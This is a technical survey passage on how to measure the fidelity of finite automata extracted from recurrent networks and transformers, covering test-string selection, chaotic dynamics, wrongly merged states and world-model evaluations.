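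The size of the effect depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose all the candidates are equally faithful, each score has a standard error of 0.01, and the errors are independent. The best score will then be too good by about 0.013 with six candidates, 0.023 with 65 and 0.029 with 300. The real effect is probably smaller, because the candidates share the same test strings, so their errors tend to rise and fall together.

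Selecting automata separately for each measure also means that the published scores may not all belong to a single automaton. In the results of Weiss and colleagues, the n-gram with the best WER differs from the one with the best NDCG on four of the ten SPiCe languages, and the best spectral automata differ on eight. Ayache and colleagues also select separately for each set of test strings. They address this in an appendix by plotting how the automata that were best on one measure and one test set score on the others, and they describe the results as stable.

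The simple solution is to choose the automaton's size using one sample and compute the score on another. For samples from the source network, this takes only more computing time, because the network can generate as many new strings as needed. Held-out data is limited, so the researcher has to divide it between the two steps.

### The case for the network's own strings

Despite these problems, strings sampled from the network are a good default. They show how closely the automaton matches the network's behaviour in use, provided that use resembles sampling from the network. Errors that almost never occur should then get almost no weight. This choice also fits the theory. The KL divergence over whole strings is a sum over prefixes, each weighted by its probability under the network, as it is in this sampling. Sample-based guarantees, such as the identity test of Agarwal and colleagues, also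 assume independent strings from the network.

There is also a practical argument for ignoring much of the rest, as the cut-offs of Weiss and colleagues do. A readable automaton has a limited number of states, and using them to copy the network's outputs on nonsense strings leaves fewer for other strings.

The argument for weighting test strings by the network's own probabilities is weaker when other people supply the input. A language model that answers questions reads prompts written by its users, and it may assign those prompts very low probability. Spieker and colleagues handle a similar case sensibly by giving each machine part in their test set equal weight and using the network's probabilities only for the outputs that follow. The argument also fails when the aim is to find rare failures or to predict what happens when someone deliberately chooses unusual input. A counterexample search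 or a separate score for rare regions is more relevant then, even though it reveals little about typical behaviour.

Publishing the error for each region along with the average would let readers apply their own weights. A reader who expected 60% of positions to fall in context 1, 10% in context 2 and 30% in context 3 could then calculate that the example automaton's mean total variation would be 0.186 rather than 0.055.

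## What does fidelity measure when the network is chaotic?

A network's dynamics are chaotic if nearby internal states move apart exponentially while staying within bounds. This makes automaton extraction difficult, because every method has to merge some different internal states. If those states later move apart, a PDFA cannot reproduce the separation, since two prefixes that lead to the same automaton state will still share a state after the same further symbols. How much this lowers fidelity depends on how strongly the network's predictions rely on the differences between the merged states.

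### Kolen's objections

In 1993, researchers usually extracted automata by dividing a recurrent network's internal state space into regions and treating each region as a state. In *Fool's Gold*, the classic warning from that year, Kolen objects that this ignores the definition of a state. In automata theory, two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, so being close together now is not enough.

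Kolen's example is a network of three tanh units with no input. It outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. All of them gave A at the start and B one step later. At step 7 the points first straddled the boundary between A and B. At step 10 they all gave A again, but by step 17 they were spreading out along a sheet, and by step 50 they filled the attractor, the set of states in which the network settles. Starting from a smaller ball only delays this, so every region of a finite partition, however fine, eventually splits.

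Someone who sees only the regions will think the network is random, because the same region sometimes leads to A and sometimes to B. Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a small nondeterministic machine from a large deterministic one. A probabilistic automaton can reproduce how often A and B occur without being faithful to the network. If the two outputs are equally common and the automaton gives each probability 0.5, its total variation distance from the network is 0.5 at every step, because the network always gives one output probability 1.

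Kolen also argues that a system's apparent complexity depends on how we observe it. Suppose a point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer writes down *r* or *l* at regular intervals to record whether it is in the right or left half. Each turn produces a run of *r*s and then a run of *l*s, whose lengths differ by at most one. The sequences from all possible speeds form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognize. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language is no longer context-free, even though the motion is the same and isn't chaotic.

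This second argument matters less for fidelity. A point with one fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs, which a finite automaton can easily handle, so the complexity comes from pooling many systems. A language model's vocabulary is also fixed, so the observer has little choice of symbols. The argument does apply when researchers create the symbols by dividing a continuous signal into intervals. Fidelity scores for two different sets of intervals are then not comparable.

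Kolen accepts that the network's dynamics may not matter to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then throws the network away. That engineer needs accuracy rather than fidelity.

### Networks that forget

Now suppose that reading a symbol always brings internal states closer together, so that the distance between any two states shrinks to at most $g$ times what it was, with $g < 1$. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that the last $k$ symbols then determine the state to within $g^k\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of units and each unit's value lies between 0 and 1. If the output is smooth, meaning that the next-symbol distribution changes by at most $c$ times the change in state, an automaton that remembers the last $k$ symbols satisfies

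$$\mathrm{TV}\big(N(u), A(u)\big) \leq c\sqrt{n}\; g^k$$

after every prefix $u$. No choice of test strings can reveal a larger error.

If the constant $c\sqrt{n}$ is 1, keeping the error below 0.01 requires $k = 7$ for $g = 0.5$ and $k = 44$ for $g = 0.9$. With two symbols, there are 128 histories of length 7 but about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ of length 44. A contracting network therefore has a faithful automaton, but it may be too large to read. In practice, many histories may lead to similar predictions, in which case they can share a state.

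Recurrent networks often start training as contractions because people initialise them with small weights, but training can change this. Tiňo and colleagues used 16 logistic units with initial weights between −0.5 and 0.5. A random matrix of this kind typically stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 2.3, and the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, so $g$ is about 0.6.

Contraction is sufficient for a faithful automaton but not necessary. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies a parity task, in which the network must track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Remembering the last $k$ bits is not enough, as with the unbounded-history languages of Weiss and colleagues. A two-state automaton can still be exact if the network sends all prefixes with an odd number of 1s to one internal vector and all other prefixes to another. The paper's extraction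 method merges prefixes that the network can no longer distinguish, leaving a finite set of states.

### A chaotic network on random bits

A simple invented network shows what happens without contraction or merging. Its internal state is a number $x$ between 0 and 1. When it reads a bit, it doubles $x$, adds an irrational constant if the bit is 1, and drops the whole-number part. The test strings are long sequences of fair coin flips with no end symbol.

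In the long run, the last $k$ bits give no information about $x$. The earlier bits have already spread $x$ evenly between 0 and 1, and reading $k$ known bits only stretches, wraps and shifts this distribution, which keeps it even. Other kinds of finite memory don't help either, because $x$ eventually becomes independent of the state of any finite automaton that reads the bits.

On a real computer, finite precision makes this network a finite automaton, but with too many states to list. If $x$ and the constant have 53 binary digits, each doubling pushes one digit out, so the last 53 bits determine $x$. The last 40 bits leave 8,192 equally likely, evenly spaced values of $x$, assuming the constant's last stored digit is 1.

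Fidelity depends on how the network uses $x$. The table shows three versions, each with the automaton that has the lowest mean KL divergence. In the last version, the test strings also contain a rare third symbol, *c*, which leaves $x$ unchanged and which the network never predicts.

| Network's probability of a 1 | Automaton's probability of a 1 | WER | NDCG, $k=2$ | Mean total variation | Mean KL (nats) |
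|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 + 0.2x$ | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0080 |
| $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.193 |
| $x$ after *c* (0.1% of positions), otherwise $0.6 + 0.2x$ | 0.5 after *c*, otherwise 0.7 | 0.0005 | 0.9999 | 0.0502 | 0.0082 |

The internal dynamics are equally chaotic in all three rows. In the first row, the automaton has a single state and ignores its input, yet it scores perfectly on top choices (WER) and ranking (NDCG) because 1 is always the more likely symbol. In the second, the same loss of detail is serious because the network's prediction can be anything from 0 to 1. The third row has the same serious error, but only after *c*, so it adds just 0.0002 to the mean total variation. Like any rare region, the region after *c* needs a separate score.

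Testing only on short strings could miss even the error in the second row. An automaton could have one state for each of the 2,047 prefixes of up to ten bits, plus a final state that always gives probability 0.5. It can copy the network exactly on strings of ten bits and so get a perfect score on every measure. On strings of 1,000 bits, its mean total variation is about 0.25, hardly better than that of a single-state automaton.

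The results also depend on the test strings being random bits. If the network generates them instead, each bit is evidence about the state that produced it. In the second version, a 1 is more likely when $x$ is large. If all values of $x$ were equally likely before the 1, some are up to three times as likely as others afterwards. An automaton with some memory can use this to do better than one with a single state.

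### What the lost detail is worth

For KL divergence, the cost of merging prefixes has an exact interpretation. Draw a prefix $U$ from the test distribution $\mu$, let $Q$ be the automaton's state after it, and draw the next symbol $S$ from the network's distribution $N(U)$. Suppose that each automaton state $q$ emits $\bar N_q$, the average of the network's distributions over the test prefixes that lead to $q$. The mean divergence is

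$$\sum_u \mu(u) \sum_\sigma N(\sigma \mid u) \ln N(\sigma \mid u) \;-\; \sum_u \mu(u) \sum_\sigma N(\sigma \mid u) \ln \bar N_{q(u)}(\sigma).$$

The first sum is $-H(S \mid U)$, where $H(S \mid U)$ is the average uncertainty (entropy) about the next symbol when the whole prefix is known. In the second sum, the logarithm is the same for all prefixes that share a state, so adding up $N(\sigma \mid u)$ over those prefixes gives their average, $\bar N_q(\sigma)$, times the state's total weight. The second sum, with its minus sign, is therefore $H(S \mid Q)$, the uncertainty when only the automaton's state is known. The result is

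$$\text{mean KL} = H(S \mid Q) - H(S \mid U) = I(S; U \mid Q),$$

which is the information that the prefix carries about the next symbol beyond what the automaton's state already provides. In the second version of the chaotic network, the uncertainty is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats for someone who knows only the automaton's state and averages 0.5 nats for someone who knows $x$. The difference is the 0.193 in the table.

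If a state emits some other distribution $A_q$, the mean rises by $\mathrm{KL}(\bar N_q \| A_q)$, weighted by how often the test prefixes reach that state. Of the 0.0124 nats in the three-context example, 0.0075 comes from merging contexts 1 and 3, and 0.0049 comes from poorly chosen probabilities. Only the second part can be removed without adding states.

Mean KL divergence doesn't measure how well an automaton tracks a chaotic network's internal state. The automaton can lose track of the state completely and still score well if the lost detail hardly affects the next symbol.

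Total variation has no such identity, but it does have simple limits. Let $D_0$ be the average total variation between the network's distributions after two prefixes, the first drawn from the test prefixes and the second drawn independently from those that lead to the same automaton state. With the best possible probabilities in each state, the automaton's mean total variation lies between $D_0/2$ and $D_0$. The lower limit holds because the automaton gives both prefixes the same distribution, so by the triangle inequality its two errors add up to at least the distance between the network's distributions. The upper limit follows because each state could copy the network's distribution after a single randomly chosen prefix, which gives an average error of $D_0$. In the second version, $D_0$ is 1/3, so the limits are 0.17 and 0.33, and the true value is 0.25.

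### Chaotic data without a chaotic network

A network can predict chaotic data without being chaotic itself, because each new symbol corrects its internal state. Tiňo and colleagues took 10,000 successive changes in a chaotic laser's activity and sorted them into four symbols. They trained networks on the first 8,000 and tested them on the rest. To extract a model, they grouped the network's internal states into at most 300 clusters and recorded how often each symbol followed each cluster. They kept the network's own transitions between internal states. This avoids Kolen's problem of regions that split, but it means the extracted model is not a finite automaton.

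Log-loss on the laser data, scaled so that a uniform guess scores 1, averaged 0.14 for both the trained networks and the models extracted from them. Models extracted from untrained networks scored 0.17, and the best variable-length Markov model, which uses a longer history only where that improves prediction, scored 0.20. These scores measure accuracy, not fidelity. The untrained networks had small weights and so were probably contractions, yet they held most of the information needed to predict a chaotic system.

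*Extracting finite-state representations from recurrent neural networks trained on chaotic symbolic sequences* (Tiňo and Köteleš, 1999) shows that a standard error measure can miss most of what a network learns from chaotic sequences. Tiňo and Köteleš trained recurrent networks to predict the next symbol of a single long chaotic sequence. Training barely changed the mean squared error. But when they let the networks generate sequences and compared these with the training sequence using entropy and cross-entropy, they found that the networks had learned much of its structure.

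Squared error on an unpredictable symbol is mostly noise. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is sometimes 0.6 and sometimes 0.4. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25, and a perfect model, which predicts the true probability each time, has 0.24. Over 1,000 symbols, though, the perfect model typically gives the observed sequence about 500 million times the probability that the constant model does. Comparing an automaton with the network's own distributions, instead of with observed symbols, avoids this noise.

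The finite-state machines that Tiňo and Köteleš extracted matched the training sequence about as well as the networks did, and sometimes better. This makes them useful as models of the sequence. But a machine that matches the sequence better than its source network does must differ from that network, so a better match is evidence against fidelity.

Tiňo and Vojtek (1998) compared networks and extracted machines by their entropy spectra, which measure how evenly probability is spread over short blocks of symbols. A parameter shifts the emphasis between common and rare blocks, so the spectrum covers rare behaviour better than a single average does. But entropy doesn't depend on which block has which probability, so an automaton that matched its network except for swapping every 0 and 1 would have the same spectrum.

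### Refining until nothing is ambiguous

If network states merged into one automaton state eventually diverge, an extraction method could keep splitting that automaton state. CrySSMEx, the algorithm in Jacobsson's *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006), does this. It starts with a single state and a set of recorded runs of the network. If an automaton state covers network states with different outputs or different successors, the algorithm splits it. It also merges automaton states when nothing in the recordings distinguishes them. It stops when the automaton is deterministic on the recorded data, but a user can stop earlier because each intermediate automaton is a usable stochastic model.

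Jacobsson lists chaotic systems among those the method can handle and tests it on one, tracking the quality of prediction, the number of states and the resources needed to predict. Extracting a deterministic machine is weak evidence of fidelity, because a machine with one state per recorded step can always reproduce the recording. The machine for a chaotic system may need nearly that many states. A deterministic machine with $n$ states and no input must eventually repeat itself, so it can produce at most $n \times 2^n$ different binary sequences. At least 97% of all binary sequences of length 1,000 therefore need more than 985 states. If the system's output looks like coin flips, the extracted machine will grow with the recording, and it must be tested on new runs to find out whether it predicts anything.

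Splitting works better when old inputs lose their influence on the network. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a version of CrySSMEx to a network that predicts the next word of simple English sentences. Its recurrent layer has 1,000 linear units, with weights scaled so that the influence of old words dies out. The network never made an ungrammatical prediction on the 200 sentences they used, but an early extracted machine with five states did. After "woman", the machine had a 4% chance of moving to a state that predicts the end of the sentence, even in places where the sentence cannot end. The network is neither random nor chaotic, so this error came entirely from merging positions that should have been separate, and further splitting can correct it.

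The number of states extracted at different resolutions helps distinguish the two situations. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, trained networks with two recurrent units to accept or reject strings from the seven Tomita languages. They divided the internal state space into a grid, extracted the largest automaton the grid allowed, and repeated this with a finer grid. The table shows four of the networks when they first learned their training strings.

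| Network | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tomita 2 | 341 | 881 |
| Tomita 5 | 21 | 7 |
| Tomita 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 |

A stable size suggests that the network behaves like a finite automaton. Rapid growth suggests that no finite automaton matches it exactly, although Blair and Pollack stress that this is evidence rather than proof. Rapid growth doesn't prove chaos either, since a network that counts without limit would also need ever more states. The fifth network shows that a coarse grid can create states that a finer one removes.

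One of the networks changed abruptly during training. After 371 passes through the data, it classified the training strings correctly, and the finer grid gave automata of up to 2,564 states. After one more pass, which moved the weights by only 0.004, the analysis ended with an exact four-state automaton. Test strings similar to the training strings would probably not reveal this change. The number of states doesn't measure error either, because a small automaton can agree with either network on most strings.

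### Almost-linear recurrent networks

More recent work designs the network so that its regions have a clear meaning. In *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) train recurrent networks to imitate physical systems from measurements. Only $P$ of the units use ReLU, and the rest are linear. Which of these $P$ units are positive determines the region, so there are up to $2^P$ regions, and within each one the update is linear apart from a constant. Giving each region a symbol turns the network's path into a string.

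Brenner and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this string settles on one symbol if and only if the network settles at a fixed point, ends in a repeating cycle if and only if the network does, and is irregular if and only if the network's path is. The symbols thus preserve the network's kind of long-run behaviour. This doesn't contradict Kolen, because a chaotic path gives a string that never repeats, which a deterministic finite automaton running without input cannot produce.

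A network with two ReLU units and three regions can capture the overall structure of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model of convection. The Rössler system, another standard chaotic model, needs only one unit and two regions. Both networks agree closely with minimal models that mathematicians had built by hand, and 20 training runs gave nearly the same regions. Capturing the exact shape and timing takes more units and regions. With ten ReLU units, the Rössler network uses 45 regions, of which four cover 80% of the data.

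A graph of the observed transitions between regions is easy to read but can be a poor probabilistic automaton. For the two-region Rössler network, every transition is possible, so the graph doesn't rule out any string of the two symbols. Adding transition frequencies makes it a Markov chain, in which the chance of leaving a region is the same at every step. The most common stay in the second region then lasts one step, whereas the network's path leaves that region after about half a turn. Matching this timing requires more states per region.

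In a chaotic system, squared prediction error soon grows large even for a good model, so Brenner and colleagues judge their networks by other measures. They use a KL divergence to compare where the real and generated paths lie in space, and a distance between the frequency spectra of the two signals. These scores compare the network with the physical system, but one could also use them to compare an automaton's output with the network's. Agreement on such long-run statistics would be weak evidence of fidelity, as agreement on n-gram counts is.

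Tamura and Tanaka (2026) report in *From Redundancy to Minimality* that training the smallest of these networks directly is often unreliable. They train a larger network, then make its ReLU units linear one at a time, which merges neighbouring regions. They never merge two regions that each contain a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. Under their assumptions, a region contains at most one fixed point, so a network that reproduces $Q$ fixed points must visit at least $Q$ regions and have at least $\log_2 Q$ ReLU units. For a chaotic circuit model with five fixed points, the minimum is five regions and three ReLU units.

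Tamura and Tanaka point out that a merged graph is only a candidate, because a network with those regions may not be able to reproduce the dynamics. They therefore retrain the reduced network, guided by the larger one, which finds minimal models much more often than direct training does. The retrained network is a new source for measuring fidelity, so a graph that describes it well may describe the original network badly. Even if every fixed point is preserved, that gives little information about how often the path moves between regions.

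### Scores by horizon and by divergence rate

Kolen's definition of a state suggests a way to score an automaton on more than one prediction at a time. For pairs of test prefixes that lead to the same automaton state, let $D_h$ be the average total variation distance between the network's two next-symbol distributions after the same $h$ symbols are added to both prefixes. The automaton gives the same prediction for both, so its average error on these extended prefixes is at least $D_h/2$, whatever probabilities it uses. In a contracting network with a smooth output, an upper bound on $D_h$ shrinks by a factor of $g$ with each added symbol, but in a chaotic network $D_h$ can start small and rise as $h$ increases.

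Suppose an extraction method merges two prefixes because they leave the chaotic bit-reading network in internal states only 0.001 apart. If the probability of a 1 is $x$, the predictions will normally also differ by 0.001, and a tolerance of 0.1 would easily allow the merge. After eight more identical symbols, the predictions differ by at least 0.256, so the automaton is wrong by at least 0.128 for one of the two prefixes. Making the states a thousand times closer would delay this by only about ten symbols. A researcher could therefore report the horizon, the number of added symbols at which $D_h$ first exceeds a chosen limit.

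None of the studies described here tests this proposed score. Weiss and colleagues make similar comparisons while building an automaton, using the suffixes in their table, but they don't use them to score the finished automaton on new pairs. Computing the score requires only the network's next-symbol distributions, but the result depends on which symbols are added. Sampling them from the network after one of the two prefixes would suit a network that generates its own text.

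A second proposal, also untested as a fidelity score, is to group test positions by how quickly the network's states diverge there. Move the internal state by a small distance $\delta_0$, let both copies of the network read the next $m$ symbols, and measure the new distance $\delta_m$. The local divergence rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{m} \ln \frac{\delta_m}{\delta_0},$$

which is negative where the network forgets and positive where small differences grow. Tiňo and colleagues note that chaotic systems usually alternate between relatively predictable periods and unpredictable ones, which often require a longer memory. Reporting the automaton's error separately for low and high rates would show whether a good average comes mainly from the predictable periods.

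The rate can still fail to distinguish the positions that matter. In the chaotic example, $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$ everywhere, so it wouldn't separate the rare positions after *c* from the rest. Measuring the change in the next-symbol distribution instead of the internal state would separate them, because moving $x$ by 0.001 changes the prediction by 0.001 after *c* and by only 0.0002 elsewhere. This version could also work for transformers, which have no internal state of fixed size to move. The researcher would instead change one early symbol of the prefix and record how much the prediction changes as more symbols follow it.

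## Can an automaton with the wrong states score well?

Even when the network is not chaotic, its predictions after two merged prefixes can differ once both are extended with the same symbols. Under Kolen's definition of a state, applied to probabilities, two prefixes share a state only if every continuation is equally likely after both, so equal next-symbol distributions are not enough. The scores in earlier sections compare predictions, so a wrong merge affects them only at positions where it changes a prediction.

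### A merge that costs nothing at first

In this example, a PDFA generates strings of three symbols. The first two are each *a* or *b* with equal probability, and the third repeats the first with probability 0.9. The PDFA needs six states: the start, two after the first symbol, two after the second, and one after the third.

The two states after the first symbol have identical next-symbol distributions, so a method that compares only these distributions will merge them. Each state has only one successor per symbol, so the method must also merge the next two states. The resulting automaton has four states, and its best prediction for the third symbol gives *a* and *b* probability 0.5 each. It predicts everything else perfectly, but at the third symbol its total variation distance from the original is 0.4 and its KL divergence is 0.368 nats.

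Now suppose that 97 random symbols, instead of one, separate the first symbol from its repetition. The correct PDFA then has 198 states and the merged one has 100. The mistake is the same, but the mean KL divergence over all predictions falls from 0.092 to 0.0037 nats, and the mean total variation falls from 0.10 to 0.004. The divergence over whole strings stays at 0.368 nats.

An automaton that matches the network exactly after every prefix cannot contain a wrong merge, but it can have too many states. In Weiss and colleagues' experiments, ALERGIA scored well with 56 states on a language that needs nine. Exact duplicate states do not affect fidelity, and standard algorithms can remove them. Duplicates with probabilities estimated from samples are harder to recognise because the estimates differ slightly.

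The smallest set of states also depends on the type of automaton. *AI in a vat* (2025) points out that merging equivalent states may not give the smallest model. Suppose the example also allowed *c* as a first symbol, after which the last symbol was *a* or *b* with equal probability. A PDFA would need a separate state after *c*, but a weighted automaton could represent that state as half the state after *a* plus half the state after *b*.

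### States with the same next prediction in a transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a transformer distinguishes belief states that give the same next-bit prediction. The process it studies repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if those two differ and 0 otherwise. An ideal observer who doesn't know where the cycle began needs 36 belief states, each a set of probabilities for the process's hidden states. Many of the 36 give the same prediction for the next bit.

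Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the belief states. The true distances between belief states explained the distances in the transformer's representation much better ($R^2 = 0.95$) than differences in next-bit probabilities did ($R^2 = 0.31$). The transformer therefore distinguished states with the same next-bit probabilities. However, the map worked well only with activations from all layers combined, not with the last layer alone. An extraction method that clusters outputs or last-layer activations could merge states that the network distinguishes.

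### Planted states

The Markovian circuit tracing experiment, whose untrained control appeared in the first section, had three levels of difficulty. At all three levels, Abdullah X used hidden Markov models with four hidden states, six symbols and the same transition probabilities. In the easy version, three of the states each emit one symbol 72% to 78% of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time.

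X trained two-layer transformers until their log-loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible. X then clustered the activations and used known labels to match the clusters to the hidden states. The table gives the KL divergence between the true and recovered transition probabilities for each version, measured on new sequences. The last two columns show how much the next-symbol distribution changed, in KL divergence, when X replaced an activation with one from another sequence.

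| Version | Loss above the optimum | Transition KL, trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Swap within a cluster | Swap between clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.009 | 0.236 |
| Medium | 0.020 | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| Hard | 0.019 | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Relative to the optimum, the networks predict about equally well in all three versions, but in the hard version the recovered transitions are hardly better than those from shuffled labels. Under the published probabilities, knowing the hidden state at every step would improve predictions by only about 0.019 nats per symbol over always predicting the average symbol frequencies. A model that ignored its input would therefore also be within 0.02 nats of the optimum, so the low loss is not evidence that these networks tracked the hidden states.

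The four planted states are also not quite the right target for a PDFA. The network sees only the symbols, and even the best guess of the hidden state is right 56% of the time in the easy version and 38% in the hard one. An optimal predictor tracks the probabilities of all four states, and the combination of these probabilities can take many more than four values. In the easy version, adding the previous cluster to the current one improved X's predictions of the next cluster by 0.011 nats, so the current cluster alone does not fully determine the odds for the next.

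### A network and a known street map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with automata that define which sequences are valid. It proves that a model whose next symbols are exactly right after every valid prefix has recovered the automaton's language, but a model that is only nearly right may not have. In one example, players drop disks into seven columns that hold 1,000 each, and a move is legal if its column is not full. A model that always gives every column probability 1/7 has no information about the board, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

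Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The state is the current intersection together with the destination, which makes about 21 million states for 4,580 intersections. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on shortest paths, on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and on random walks, then applied three tests:

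- The next-token test checks whether the network's top choice is a legal move.
- The compression test takes two routes to the same state and samples 30 continuations from the network after one of them. The pair passes if every move in every continuation also has a probability above 0.01 after the other route.
- The distinction test takes routes to two different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are valid after only one of them. Recall is the share of the map's separating continuations that also separate the states for the network. Precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that are correct on the map.

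They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's move with the legal move it ranked last.

| Training data | Next-token test | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

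The results for the board game Othello show a similar contrast. Two networks did about equally well on earlier tests of legal moves, but the one trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00 and the one trained on synthetic games had 0.98.

The compression test is strict because one violation in 30 continuations fails the pair. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of containing a violation, half the pairs would fail. With continuations of 40 moves, that rate is about one violation in 1,700 moves. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next move, the random-walk network scored 100% instead of 50%.

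The scores also depend on the 0.01 threshold. A move with probability 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other counts as a violation, while probabilities of 0.90 and 0.02 count as agreement. In a smaller run, lowering the threshold from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ raised the random-walk network's compression from 0.46 to 0.99 but lowered its distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11. Measuring the distance between next-symbol distributions at each step would avoid the threshold when comparing probabilistic models.

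### What the compression failures mean

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) note that a transformer can look up any earlier symbol, so training it only to predict the next symbol does not push it to compress the past into a single state. They added an objective that trains the network to predict its own next internal state. On the random walks, this raised the compression score from 0.65 under ordinary training to 0.71, with the same number of passes through the data. A third method scored only 0.32 on compression, but 87% of its rides were valid under frequent random detours, against 85% for ordinary training. A network's compression score therefore does not reliably predict how well it handles detours.

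Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, could identify the current intersection from the original random-walk network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected for the compression test, including the 94 that failed, the activations after both routes indicated the correct shared intersection. Moving the destination farther away, which makes the continuations longer, lowered compression from 0.983 to 0.167, but the activations at the end of the routes still almost always indicated the right place.

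Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network has a faithful map but fails to track its position during long, unusual rides. This is good evidence against the claim that it never learned the streets. But the two routes still aren't equivalent for the network, because it assigns different probabilities to their continuations. An automaton extracted to imitate the network would have to reproduce those failures, so it would need different states from the true street map.

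### Checks for an extracted automaton

The same tests can check an extracted automaton if it takes the place of the street map. For compression, choose two prefixes $u$ and $v$ that lead to the same automaton state, sample continuations $w$ from the network after $u$, and average

$$\ln \frac{P_N(w \mid u)}{P_N(w \mid v)},$$

where $P_N(w \mid u)$ is the probability that the network continues $u$ with $w$. The result estimates the KL divergence between the two futures, which is zero if the merge is correct. For the prefixes *a* and *b* in the three-symbol example, it is 1.76 nats, while a comparison of only the next symbol gives zero.

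The distinction test compares prefixes that lead to different automaton states, using continuations for which the automaton's predictions differ. If the network's predictions never differ on these continuations, the automaton has probably split a state unnecessarily.

Like the horizon score for chaotic networks, both checks depend on which continuations the researcher uses. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) compares chess positions in a related way, using the legal move sequences of length $m$ from each. The number of sequences grows exponentially with $m$, so the method samples them, and the choice of $m$ limits which differences it can find.

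Another check replaces the network's internal state after a prefix $u$ with its internal state after another prefix $v$. In a recurrent network, swapping the hidden state has the same effect as replacing the prefix, so it adds nothing to the continuation check. In a transformer, the effect can differ because later positions can still attend to the original prefix. If $u$ and $v$ reach the same automaton state and the swap leaves later predictions unchanged, the network may not be using the swapped activation. A researcher therefore also needs to swap activations between prefixes that reach different automaton states, which should change the predictions.

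X made both kinds of swap, but apparently after the last layer. A swap there can change only the prediction at that position, so the test could not detect a merge like the one in the three-symbol example. Beckmann and colleagues edited an earlier layer, removing the direction that represents the current intersection and adding the one for another intersection. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then made the move that led from the new intersection to the destination. It did so in only 8% when the edit used the directions of random intersections.

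*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) instead measures how many active neurons two prompts share, both when they lead to the same state and when they lead to different states. This is weaker evidence about whether the prompts are equivalent, because two prompts can activate different neurons and still have the same distribution over continuations.

### When the outputs are enough

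Someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs may not need the right states. Vafa and colleagues' shortest-path network found the shortest route for 97% of new trips despite a compression score of 0.10. Some confusions between states are also harmless. In the network that Beckmann and colleagues studied, intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations, so mistaking one for another often still produces a legal move. If an automaton has few states, merging such intersections may be the best way to use those states.

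This defence holds if the strings in use resemble the test strings, including in length, and if average error is the right measure. Small changes to the input can undermine it. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-path network's moves with detours, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 66%.

It also fails when someone wants to reuse the states for another task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on small datasets that gave each true state a random label of 0 or 1, then checked whether new inputs in the same state received the same label. A transformer trained on a line of five positions always chose legal moves, but scored only 0.48 out of 1 for treating inputs in the same state alike. In Othello, networks that did better on these tests also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, although the comparison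 covered only five types of network.

The states matter most to someone who reads the automaton as an explanation of the network. In the version of the invented example with 97 random symbols in between, the merged automaton has a mean total variation of only 0.004. A person who studied its diagram would wrongly conclude that the first symbol has no effect on the rest of the string.
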